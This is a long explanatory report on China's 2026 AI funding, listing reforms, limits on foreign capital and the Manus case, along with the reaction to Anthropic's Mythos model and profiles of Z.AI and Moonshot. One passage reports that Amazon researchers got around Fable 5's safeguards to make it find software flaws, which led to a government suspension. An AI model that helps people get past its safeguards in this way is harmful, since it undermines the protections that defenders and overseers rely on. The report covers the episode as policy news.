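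DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control. The new investors gave up their votes, and he owns 99 percent of the company that manages their partnership. Investors who asked for better terms were generally told there was nothing to negotiate, according to 杨, and they received little information about DeepSeek. At least one state investor stayed out because it would not invest through the partnership.

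Yicai Global attributes DeepSeek's doubled target to strong investor demand. According to The Information, DeepSeek wanted more money because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and because it feared an AI bubble. Both could be true, since a company that expects a crash has good reason to accept money while investors are eager.

DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare its STAR Market listing, a person familiar with the matter confirmed to the newspaper 每日经济新闻. The bank must check DeepSeek's claims, but its investment arm has about 8 billion yuan in the company, which gives it a conflict of interest beyond its fee.

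### Two trillion yuan for data centers?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. The NDRC was one of the agencies drafting the plan, according to The Standard's *China prepares US295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026), which cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources. At least 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese, leaving little room for the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026).

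The plan is part of a larger program called "Six Networks," according to Gestión's *Data centers* (2026), a Spanish-language version of the Bloomberg story. The other five networks are for water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Beijing hopes building the networks will also support economic growth.

On July 31 the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This is a forecast rather than a government budget, and Jiang said most of the money would come from companies. The estimate came from unnamed institutions, and officials were still working out detailed plans for the six networks, as 刘 reported in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026). It is unclear whether the 4 trillion yuan includes the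 2 trillion yuan plan in the Bloomberg report. Lee still described that plan as a work in progress in late August.

Construction began before the plan. Companies and local governments had more than 150 data center projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026, according to the state broadcaster 央视's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). In August, Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth 136.1 billion yuan. One center in Zhengzhou already runs 60,000 Chinese AI chips.

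State-owned companies are building some of this capacity, but private companies spend more. China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan in its computing network in the first half of the year. Tencent's capital spending, mainly on data centers and AI chips, was 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter alone, and Alibaba's was 67.7 billion.

If Tencent and Alibaba kept up that pace, together they would spend about 480 billion yuan a year. The NDRC's forecast works out to 800 billion a year for the whole country. Not all of the two companies' spending is on computing in China, but the comparison suggests that the forecast could come true without a huge increase in government spending.

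A developer such as Moonshot would benefit from this investment as a customer if the new data centers offered it more computing power at a lower price. It would not receive any of the investment as cash.

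## Why did Beijing limit foreign money in its AI companies?

Beijing wanted its AI companies to have plenty of money, but it did not want American investors to gain influence over them or help move them abroad. In spring 2026, while state funds were buying into model developers, the planning ministry told some of those developers to refuse American capital. Regulators also pressed start-ups to move their legal ownership to China before going public. The ministry ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that Meta had already bought.

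The limits were selective. Foreigners could still buy shares in Z.AI and MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange. In June 2025, China had introduced a 10 percent tax credit for foreign investors who reinvested their profits in industries the government wants to encourage, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

### The instruction to refuse American capital

Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* (April 24, 2026) is the original account of the instruction. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the planning ministry (the NDRC) and other agencies had recently instructed several private technology companies to reject money of American origin in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg had only one source each for its reports that Moonshot and StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai, had received this guidance.

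Reuters reported similar limits for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs one of China's most popular chatbots. It first wrote that regulators had "told" the company about the limits, then corrected this to say they had "decided on" them. Regulators also did not want ByteDance to let existing shareholders sell to American investors without government approval. Such sales bring the company no new money, so this restriction would hurt the employees and early investors who want to sell.

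The NDRC did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Bloomberg describes the instruction as requiring permission for American investment, not banning it. The rule could affect funds with Chinese managers, because much of the venture money behind Chinese technology companies originally came from American pension funds and university endowments. Bloomberg does not explain how the agencies would treat Chinese-managed funds that hold American money.

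### How the offshore structure works

Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, as do Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to The Decoder. Funds that invest in dollars usually prefer this arrangement. They can buy and sell shares outside China, where Chinese currency controls do not get in the way, and the parent company can list on a foreign exchange. The law firm Han Kun (2020) describes two versions, one based on ownership and the other on contracts. A company typically builds the structure as follows:

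1. The founders set up a company in the Cayman Islands, and investors buy shares in it.
2. The Cayman company sets up a Hong Kong company, which in turn owns a subsidiary in mainland China.
3. In the ownership version, the subsidiary owns the Chinese business. In the contract version, the founders or other Chinese citizens own the business, and they sign contracts that give the subsidiary control of it and a right to its profits.
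4. The Cayman company goes public, and the investors can sell their shares on the exchange.

Lawyers call the business in the contract version a variable interest entity, or VIE. Companies use this version in industries where China limits foreign ownership. For example, foreigners may own no more than half of a company that provides certain internet and telecommunications services, according to a Hong Kong listing document from April 2026. A VIE lets foreign investors finance such a business without legally owning any of it. The term "red chip" covers Chinese businesses with offshore parents, though some writers use it only for the ownership version.

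Alibaba, Tencent and other investors in Moonshot owned shares in a Cayman company whose value depended on its contracts with the Chinese business. They had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side, while Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, owned about 79 percent of the mainland company, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026).

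### Why regulators wanted companies to unwind it

In March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to dismantle their offshore structures before listing. It was concerned about unclear ownership and regulatory risk, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Three people told Reuters that the NDRC worried the government could not properly oversee how these companies used the money they raised by listing (*Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, Reuters report in Khaleej Times, 2026). A Cayman company can keep that money outside China, and critics have long accused red chips of helping capital leave the country.

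State investment gave AI companies another reason to replace an offshore parent with a Chinese one. A state fund that wants to buy shares in a Cayman company needs approval to invest abroad, even if the business is in Shanghai. *Chinese AI Startup StepFun Prepares IPO by Unwinding Offshore Finance Structure* (2026) cites two people who told Reuters that StepFun, which has many state backers, decided for this reason that a Chinese parent suited it better. Beijing's funding of AI companies therefore reinforced its limits on foreign money, because an offshore parent made less sense as a developer took more state money.

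The offshore structure remained legal, but few companies could still list with it, though MiniMax did in January. Withers reports that the CSRC approved only one red-chip listing in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025. The 2025 figure looks too high for a single quarter, because Han Kun's count, which Reuters cites, implies about 26 approvals of companies with offshore parents in all of 2025, or six or seven per quarter. Even by that count, approvals fell steeply.

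### How far Moonshot got

Moonshot first asked for an exemption to keep its corporate structure. In mid-May it told shareholders it would begin dismantling the structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

To do this, a company has to replace its investors' offshore shares with shares in the Chinese business. Moonshot also had to renegotiate its investors' exit terms, including their rights to make the company buy back their stakes. Caixin estimated that such an overhaul takes six to 12 months, plus time for official reviews. It can also lead to large tax bills.

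Moonshot could keep its foreign shareholders. It planned to turn its Chinese company into a joint venture in which dollar funds could retain their stakes. State investors were also joining them. Yicai Global (2026) reported that the Beijing AI Industry Fund and China Mobile were among the new shareholders in May.

To prepare for the listing, the mainland company became a joint-stock company on July 29, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*. Moonshot filed for its Hong Kong listing in early September, before finishing the restructuring. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* cites a November 13 Wall Street Journal report that Moonshot was deactivating the Cayman company and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company. The process was therefore near its end six months after the message to shareholders, but by early December there was no report that it was complete.

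It is also unclear what rights the foreign investors will have afterward. In May, The Next Web reported in *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* that Moonshot had not said whether it would have to rewrite its investors' dollar investments as yuan investments.

### How Meta bought Manus and had to give it up

Manus makes an AI agent that can do tasks such as market research and coding. Its founders started the company in Wuhan and Beijing and launched the product in March 2025. Weeks later the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million.

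The investment drew criticism in the United States, and the Treasury investigated whether it broke American rules. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its operations in China. In December Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion.

China's Ministry of Commerce announced in January that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, which probably gave Beijing leverage over a company that was legally Singaporean. On April 27 the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the purchase. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). This was the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment.

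Under those rules, a foreign investor in a key technology has to apply for review before the deal closes if it will own more than half of the company or significantly influence it. Meta and Manus had not applied. Withers explains that many foreign investors saw little point in applying because the rules set no specific penalty for failing to do so. The government's strongest power was to order the parties to undo the deal, and the NDRC now did so.

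The rules do not cover small stakes in technology companies if the stakes give investors no significant influence. That may be why the NDRC used informal instructions for Moonshot and StepFun, whose American investors would probably have held such stakes.

In August 2026 a group of former investors, including Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, bought Manus back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) cites a person close to Manus who said that Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part, and that Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. Tencent's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, so an offshore registration did not disqualify a buyer whose business was Chinese.

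On these figures, Meta recovered roughly what it had paid. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* reported that Manus had to delete some of the data its users had created since December 29. By October Manus had raised more than $500 million from investors and was reopening its Beijing office, according to Peng. The order thus brought part of the business back to China, though Meta kept what it had learned in the months it owned the company.

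### The American limits

Washington restricted the same kind of investment before Beijing did. President Joe Biden ordered limits in August 2023, and the outbound investment rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It applies to Americans who invest in certain AI, semiconductor and quantum technology companies in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau.

The rule bans the investments that Washington considers most dangerous, such as those in some advanced chip designs and AI applications. Investors have to notify the Treasury of other investments in the three fields after the deal closes. They must work out which category a deal falls into, because the Treasury does not review deals in advance. Mistakes can lead to fines, and deliberate violations to criminal charges.

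The Treasury issued its first fine under the rule in October 2026, over an investment in a Chinese company working on AI for robots. So its investigation of Benchmark had not produced a fine by then.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that American export controls restrict chips and not capital, and that Western banks were helping to prepare Moonshot's listing. However, the American outbound investment rule does restrict capital, so an American fund that wanted to invest in a Chinese model developer in late 2026 could face limits from both Washington and Beijing.

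The two governments' concerns also reinforced each other in the Manus case. Criticism of American money in a Chinese AI company came shortly before Manus left China. Its departure and sale alarmed Beijing, which had until then encouraged ambitious companies to seek foreign partners and investors.

### Were the limits worth the cost?

The Manus case is the best argument for the limits. A Chinese team built a successful product, moved abroad within months of taking money from the American firm Benchmark, and sold the company to an American competitor. If other start-ups had done the same, China could have lost their technology and their engineers. But there is no public evidence that Benchmark asked Manus to move, and the security review rules were enough to reverse the sale.

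The argument for keeping small American investors out of Moonshot is weaker. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, so American competitors can study it without owning any of the company. An investor might still learn about unpublished research or influence where the company puts its staff. Beijing also had reason to keep its developers from depending on American money, since Washington had already shown that it could restrict it.

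The limits cost the leading developers little capital. Foreign venture funds had been retreating from China for years, and Moonshot's valuation nearly tripled in the months after the instruction. Wang argues that the American rule will do little to slow Chinese AI because a shortage of funding is not holding the industry back. If so, Beijing's own limits should also do little harm to the industry as a whole. But less famous start-ups may have few Chinese investors to choose from, and foreign interest in China had begun to recover after DeepSeek's success in 2025.

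The limits hurt investors more when they want to sell. Selling to an American company is now risky for any AI start-up with Chinese roots, even one that has moved to Singapore. Investors who switch to shares in a Chinese company face currency controls and a 12-month lock-up after the listing, according to Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities Futures Professional Association. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, expects the stricter rules to improve the quality of listed companies in the long run. Even so, a fund that is less sure of getting its money out will pay less for a stake or invest elsewhere.

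The limits also did little harm partly because Chinese investors were so eager to invest in mid-2026. After technology shares fell that autumn, developers could need foreign money more just as it became harder to accept.

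## How much of the push was a response to Mythos?

Beijing's push began before Mythos. When Anthropic introduced the model in April 2026, the National AI Industry Investment Fund was already 15 months old, and the CSRC had announced ten months earlier that it might open the fifth listing standard to AI companies. Alarm over Mythos may have led officials to act sooner or spend more, but the public evidence for this is mostly timing and unnamed sources.

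### What Mythos could do in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a computer.

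Earlier models could find software flaws but were poor at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of exploit writing on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. A thousand searches for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000.

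Outsiders could check few of these findings at first. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. It hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

Governments had reason to worry because banks, hospitals and power companies in many countries run the same software. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers could gain the advantage first. Early access to the model therefore mattered, and Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, all American, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software.

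This looked threatening from China. An American company had a private list of thousands of unfixed flaws, many in software that China also used. The company was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government, and it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

Mythos's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for that purpose. Chinese developers could therefore expect their own models to gain the same ability if they became good enough. That gave Beijing a security reason to support ordinary commercial developers as well as specialized security firms.

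### The reaction in China

Chinese technology media mostly took Anthropic's claims seriously, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese security companies, which had no access to the model, would have to find and fix flaws on their own, leaving banks, energy companies and hospitals exposed for longer. This argument is strongest for Chinese-made software, because Anthropic was reporting flaws in open-source programs to their maintainers, and anyone can install the resulting fixes.

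Founder Park, a publication for start-up founders, described a commercial danger for developers that trail the leaders. They can learn from the best models while those are on public sale, including by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). They would lose that help if the leaders stopped selling these models to the public.

Alarm seems to have spread slowly. In May, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese security experts were beginning to warn of AI-powered attacks, according to *From scepticism to concern*, a news digest from The Unvarnished AI Gazette. On June 4, Li Yan, an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a government-affiliated think tank, discussed Mythos by name. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) warned that the breakthrough and the growing power of a few technology companies could intensify competition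 between countries.

The nuclear comparison comes from the August Wall Street Journal article, which said "some Chinese officials" likened Mythos to a nuclear weapon of the AI era. The Journal did not name the officials or their ministries. CIA director John Ratcliffe also likened advanced AI models to nuclear weapons in June, according to OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

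Bloomberg's reporting from early August supports the Journal's account of the alarm. Its unnamed sources said officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* relayed that Beijing had no immediate plans to act against American developers but was preparing possible countermeasures. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasted these private fears with China's public promotion of cheap, open AI.

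Two news organizations have reported the alarm, but the claim that it led to the fund and the new listing rules comes only from the Journal.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

China had no official access to Anthropic's models even before Mythos. In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its rules because Chinese companies were still using its models through subsidiaries in other countries, as it explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rules excluded Chinese-controlled companies wherever they were based. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Global Times report from that month. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed using technology and trade as political weapons. Many Chinese programmers nevertheless kept using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding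 assistant, according to ChinaTalk.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The Commerce Department used national security export controls to do this (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

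The US government withdrew Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get around its safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic later argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was a minor problem, because weaker models found the same flaws in its tests. One of them was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, which could also reproduce the one exploit in the researchers' report.

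On June 26 the US government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in the same period the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The order barely changed what Chinese companies could legally use, but it proved that Washington could cut off customers around the world, including those in allied countries, from a commercial model within hours. This gave Chinese companies that used American models through intermediaries more reason to switch to domestic ones. It also gave foreign companies more reason to consider Chinese open-weight models, which they can keep running on their own computers whatever a government later decides.

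That could be worth a lot to Chinese developers. At a Shanghai AI conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found that text chatbots earned little in China and that foreign demand was driving the developers' growth (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

Investors were enthusiastic about Chinese developers during the suspension. On June 22 the business publication Caixin asked whether Z.AI deserved its valuation as "China's Anthropic," according to the list of related stories in Caixin's *Anthropic最强模型解除出口限制 新模型价格不变但成本增高* (2026). Z.AI's shares peaked four days later. But the CSRC announced its listing reform in the same weeks, so the share price cannot show whether the suspension or the reform mattered more.

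### Which measures came before Mythos?

The order to Anthropic came five days before the Shanghai exchange published its guideline for large-model developers. Officials are unlikely to have written 15 articles of listing rules in that time. Mythos had been public for ten weeks, so it could more plausibly have influenced the rules, but the plan to admit AI companies was much older.

On June 18, 2025, Wu Qing announced that the CSRC would resume use of the fifth standard, which it had suspended in 2023, and might extend it to AI and other new industries (China Daily, *STAR Market reforms good for tech gains*, 2025). The CSRC issued its written opinions the same day (Wang, *STAR Market's Tech Growth Tier*, 2025). In a speech that day, Qiu Yong, the chairman of the Shanghai exchange, promised wider use of the standard (Shanghai Securities News, *Accelerating the Development of A Coordinated Market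 Ecosystem for Investment and Financing*, 2025).

By September 2025, the exchange had held preliminary talks with several companies in AI, commercial spaceflight and the low-altitude economy (Huang, 2025, *STAR Market's Fifth Set of Listing Standards Expansion Underway*). On March 10, 2026, four weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, the exchange said it would "steadily advance" the extension to more industries (Qi, 2026, *SSE*). The government's annual work report had also just promised a "green channel" for the listings and mergers of companies working on key technologies.

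| Date | Measure | Stated purpose | Timing relative to Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | National AI Industry Investment Fund | Finance early-stage AI companies | 15 months before |
| June 2025 | The CSRC names AI for the fifth listing standard | Help technology companies list before they make a profit | Ten months before |
| 2025 | National venture capital guidance fund | Finance priority industries and attract other investors | Before |
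| March 2026 | The Shanghai exchange promises to extend the fifth standard | Support technological innovation | Four weeks before |
| June 2026 | The National AI Industry Investment Fund joins DeepSeek's first outside round | None reported | Ten weeks after |
| June 17, 2026 | Guideline for large-model developers | Carry out the 2025 reform and help pay for research, computing and staff | Ten weeks after |
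| June and July 2026 | Plans for a national computing network | Add computing capacity and support economic growth | Two to four months after |

In its June 2026 release, the Shanghai Stock Exchange presented the guideline as a way to carry out the CSRC's 2025 opinions. It called large models a focal point of "global technological competition" but did not mention Mythos.

Wu gave another reason in his speech that day, according to Global Times, which was that major stock markets were changing their rules to attract innovative companies and China wanted to take the same opportunity. Z.AI and MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong, so Shanghai's concern about competition was realistic. Tian Yun, an economist interviewed by Global Times, linked the measures to China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 and to the global AI race.

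#### Chinese official texts

No published government document is known to cite Mythos as a reason for the fund or the listing rules. When US officials threatened sanctions over a different issue, distillation, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused them of using technology and trade as political tools.

The sharpest attack on Anthropic came in August from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, its post, "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease," described American proposals for controlling AI as an attempt to make China accept rules partly written by American companies. The post was a public message ahead of talks with Washington and set no investment policy.

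Officials' silence about Mythos is only weak evidence against the Journal's account. A securities regulator would not normally name a foreign company's product in its rules, and would be even less likely to admit that the product frightened the government. "Global technological competition" could include Mythos, but officials could have used the same phrase if Mythos had never been released.

### Other explanations for the push

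**Chip controls.** American limits on chip exports are older than Mythos. If they were the main cause, we would expect the state to have put most of its money into chips and computing and to have started years earlier, which it did. The third phase of the Big Fund, which dates from 2024, is almost six times as large as the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that the Chinese people they met complained most about export controls and American blacklists. Chip controls explain the listing reform less directly, though developers need more money when computing is scarce and expensive.

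DeepSeek's January 2025 model may have convinced officials that Chinese developers could compete with American ones. If so, new support should have followed within months, as the CSRC's announcement did in June 2025. The National AI Industry Investment Fund fits less well, because it dates from the same month as the model and a 60 billion yuan fund takes time to arrange. The CSRC also named rocket makers and drone companies, whose prospects had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

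If Beijing was mainly trying to make up for a lack of private money, it would also have helped other industries with high costs and late profits. The listing reforms did this, with rules for rocket makers and plans for fields such as quantum technology. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) also presented the guideline as help for developers short of money. According to the Journal, the investment bank Jefferies calculated that Chinese technology companies had been investing less than a fifth as much as American ones. But a shortage of money cannot explain why a state fund bought a stake in DeepSeek, which had more willing investors than it needed.

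**Existing plans.** The push has three features that would be likely if officials were carrying out an existing program. The guideline cites the 2025 opinions, rocket makers got their rules before AI companies as officials took the chosen industries one at a time, and officials announced both rounds of reform at the annual Lujiazui Forum. A June 2025 commentary by China National Radio traced the program back to a 2023 central financial conference and to measures that seven government agencies issued in May 2025.

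Local governments also had their own reasons. Graylin and colleagues reported that superiors judge local leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor who wants to do well on these measures will court AI companies regardless of what Anthropic releases.

Existing plans best explain the order and timing of the measures, but not why Beijing made AI a priority. Chip controls and DeepSeek's success help explain that. These explanations are compatible, and Mythos could have added to the effect of each.

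The central requirement in the listing rules is large-scale use, which a developer can meet with a modest model and many customers. If fear of Mythos had shaped the rules, they would probably have favored the most powerful models or those with strong cybersecurity skills. A listing by ModelBest, which makes small models for phones and cars, would do very little to protect China from a model like Mythos.

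Fear of losing access to American models fits the policy better, because it gives Beijing a reason to want domestic models of every kind, including small ones for everyday products. The Journal describes officials as alarmed by Mythos, but it gives Washington's power to block foreigners from the top American models as the motive for the fund and the listing rules. However, Anthropic's 2025 restrictions had already shown Chinese companies that they could lose access, so Mythos at most made an existing worry more urgent.

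### Did Mythos speed up the policy?

The best evidence for an acceleration is that AI developers got their guideline before low-altitude companies, although the CSRC had named both industries at the same time. AI developers had theirs by mid-June 2026, while the city of Shanghai's plan was still calling for one for low-altitude companies. In March the exchange had promised only steady progress and had not given a date for AI.

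But AI could easily have come first even without Mythos. Z.AI and MiniMax were already large enough to list in Hong Kong, and the Shanghai exchange had been talking to AI companies since at least September 2025. A guideline was therefore likely in 2026 anyway, and Mythos probably brought it forward by a few months at most.

Mythos could have had a larger effect on how much state investors were willing to spend. They put far more into DeepSeek's second round than into its first, and the second began after the US order had shown how quickly foreign customers could lose access. But the second round was also about twice as large overall. The telecom and financial companies that supplied most of the state money had commercial reasons to invest, and none of them is known to have mentioned Mythos.

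There is better evidence that Mythos affected diplomacy. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, AI safety returned to the public agenda of US-China talks in May 2026 for the first time since a Geneva meeting two years earlier, and Mythos may have been an important reason.

Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, including some unreleased ones, according to July press reports that Graylin and colleagues cite. The heads of Chinese AI labs told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. Such limits would resemble Washington's treatment of Mythos, and Chinese developers would lose some of the foreign customers that the June shutdown had given them a chance to win.

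## Who are Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, and how did Z.AI and Moonshot AI grow?

Tang Jie taught Yang Zhilin at Tsinghua University, and the companies they founded now compete. The state paid for much of the research around them and supported Z.AI in its early years. But Z.AI raised about eight times as much from the Hong Kong stock market in 2026 as it had previously raised from all its private investors.

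### From one laboratory to two companies

Tang, who was 49 in August 2026, comes from a remote part of Sichuan province and has worked at Tsinghua since his doctorate. His field was data mining, the search for hidden patterns in large sets of data. He told the technology writer Mehran Gul that he stayed in China because he thought he could do something big there and help the country. Most public information about the two men's early careers comes from the Wall Street Journal profile that To Vima carried.

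Tang Jie's laboratory had a reputation for hard work. Kevin Zhong, who worked there briefly as a master's student, recalled that researchers sometimes stayed until 3 a.m. to finish their tests. He also said the team knew how to make money from its research. Tang ran a data-analytics platform whose clients included Google and IBM, and he later used it to help fund Z.AI.

Yang comes from southern China. He began intensive programming training at 17 and competed in the national informatics olympiad. At Tsinghua he developed machine-learning algorithms with Tang, who nominated him for the university's top academic award. He then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, graduating in 2019, according to Combs (2026), in *Who is Zhilin Yang?*

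That year Yang was the first author of the paper on XLNet, a language model from Carnegie Mellon and Google that beat Google's widely used BERT on 20 language tasks. He also helped create Transformer-XL, which let a model draw on earlier passages of a long text. He was already a leading researcher in the technology Moonshot would sell when he founded the company.

In 2018 Beijing cleared the way for researchers at state universities and institutes to start companies and market their technology. Tang spun Z.AI out of his laboratory the next year. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Z.AI set out to build a model as good.

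Yang returned to China and helped with Tang's research while deciding to start his own company. He and Tang helped write the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, the method that gave Z.AI's models their name. In 2023, Yang founded Moonshot, which competes with Z.AI. An avid rock drummer, he gave the company a Chinese name that means "dark side of the moon," after the Pink Floyd album.

### The Tsinghua network

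Much of the industry drew people from Tsinghua. In 2005 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, set up the "Yao class" there for the most talented students. Two more former Tsinghua researchers, one from the Yao class, founded model developers in Shanghai. ModelBest also grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory.

Methods also spread between people who had not worked together, because Chinese developers publish their research and often release their models. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek did not come from Tang's laboratory, but Moonshot's K2 and K3 models use designs that DeepSeek invented or showed to work. DeepSeek, in turn, adopted a training technique that Moonshot had improved. The Journal also reports that Liang and Tang talked in 2023, the year DeepSeek began.

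The two companies share some investors. The venture capitalist Neil Shen invested in Z.AI, and his firm HSG invested in Moonshot. The delivery company Meituan has invested in both.

This openness helps explain how several Chinese companies caught up with American developers at nearly the same time. It also makes it hard for any of them to stay ahead of the others, which is bad for investors who pay a high price for one company.

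### What the state paid for

The state paid for research at universities such as Tsinghua, used its funds to invest in start-ups, and bought some of their first products. The Journal gives no amounts for these. It reports that Tang had raised about $1.25 billion by mid-2025 from large Chinese technology companies, Shen and state-backed funds, but does not say how much of that came from the state.

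The university research probably mattered most, because it began long before investors were interested in large language models and both founders trained in it. The 2018 rule cost the state little, but it allowed Tang to turn that research into a business.

In the first half of 2025, Z.AI earned 85 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers. Governments and state-owned companies often buy AI this way to keep their data in-house, but private companies do too, so the share is a rough measure of how much the early customers mattered. A year later it was 14 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

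Z.AI's growth came from customers who pay to use its models over the internet, not from its installation business, which brought in roughly 160 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and 130 million a year later. Government contracts may have helped the company survive until it had a popular product, but they do not explain its growth in 2026.

Moonshot also received state money, but at a later stage. It raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 from investors including Meituan, the Chinese private equity firm CPE and the state-owned China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

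### How good are their models?

#### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 17, 2026, and let anyone download, change and sell it. According to 财经网's *智谱冲刺万亿市值又回落* (2026), the model ranked first among globally available models on Code Arena, a third-party site where users judge the software that AI models write. Anthropic had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the US government's order five days before the release, so the ranking does not show that GLM-5.2 was better than those two models.

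Price was another attraction. Gao Chengfei, a branding expert quoted by 财经网, said Z.AI charged software developers a sixth of what Anthropic charged for Claude.

In June Elon Musk predicted that China would not match Anthropic's Fable model until the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied on X, "Won't take that long." In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3, which it said matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity and led other open-source models on key benchmarks.

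Both statements about GLM-5.3 are company claims. The comparison with Mythos 5 is especially hard for outsiders to check because few can use that model. It also covers only one skill, so even if it is correct, GLM-5.3 could be well behind Mythos 5 in other areas.

#### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 17, a month after Washington's order against Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that Moonshot called K3 the world's largest open-weight model and said its performance approached Fable's.

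Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* adds that the model understands images and can work with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for several long books. The post also describes two features of the model's internal design that Moonshot developed itself.

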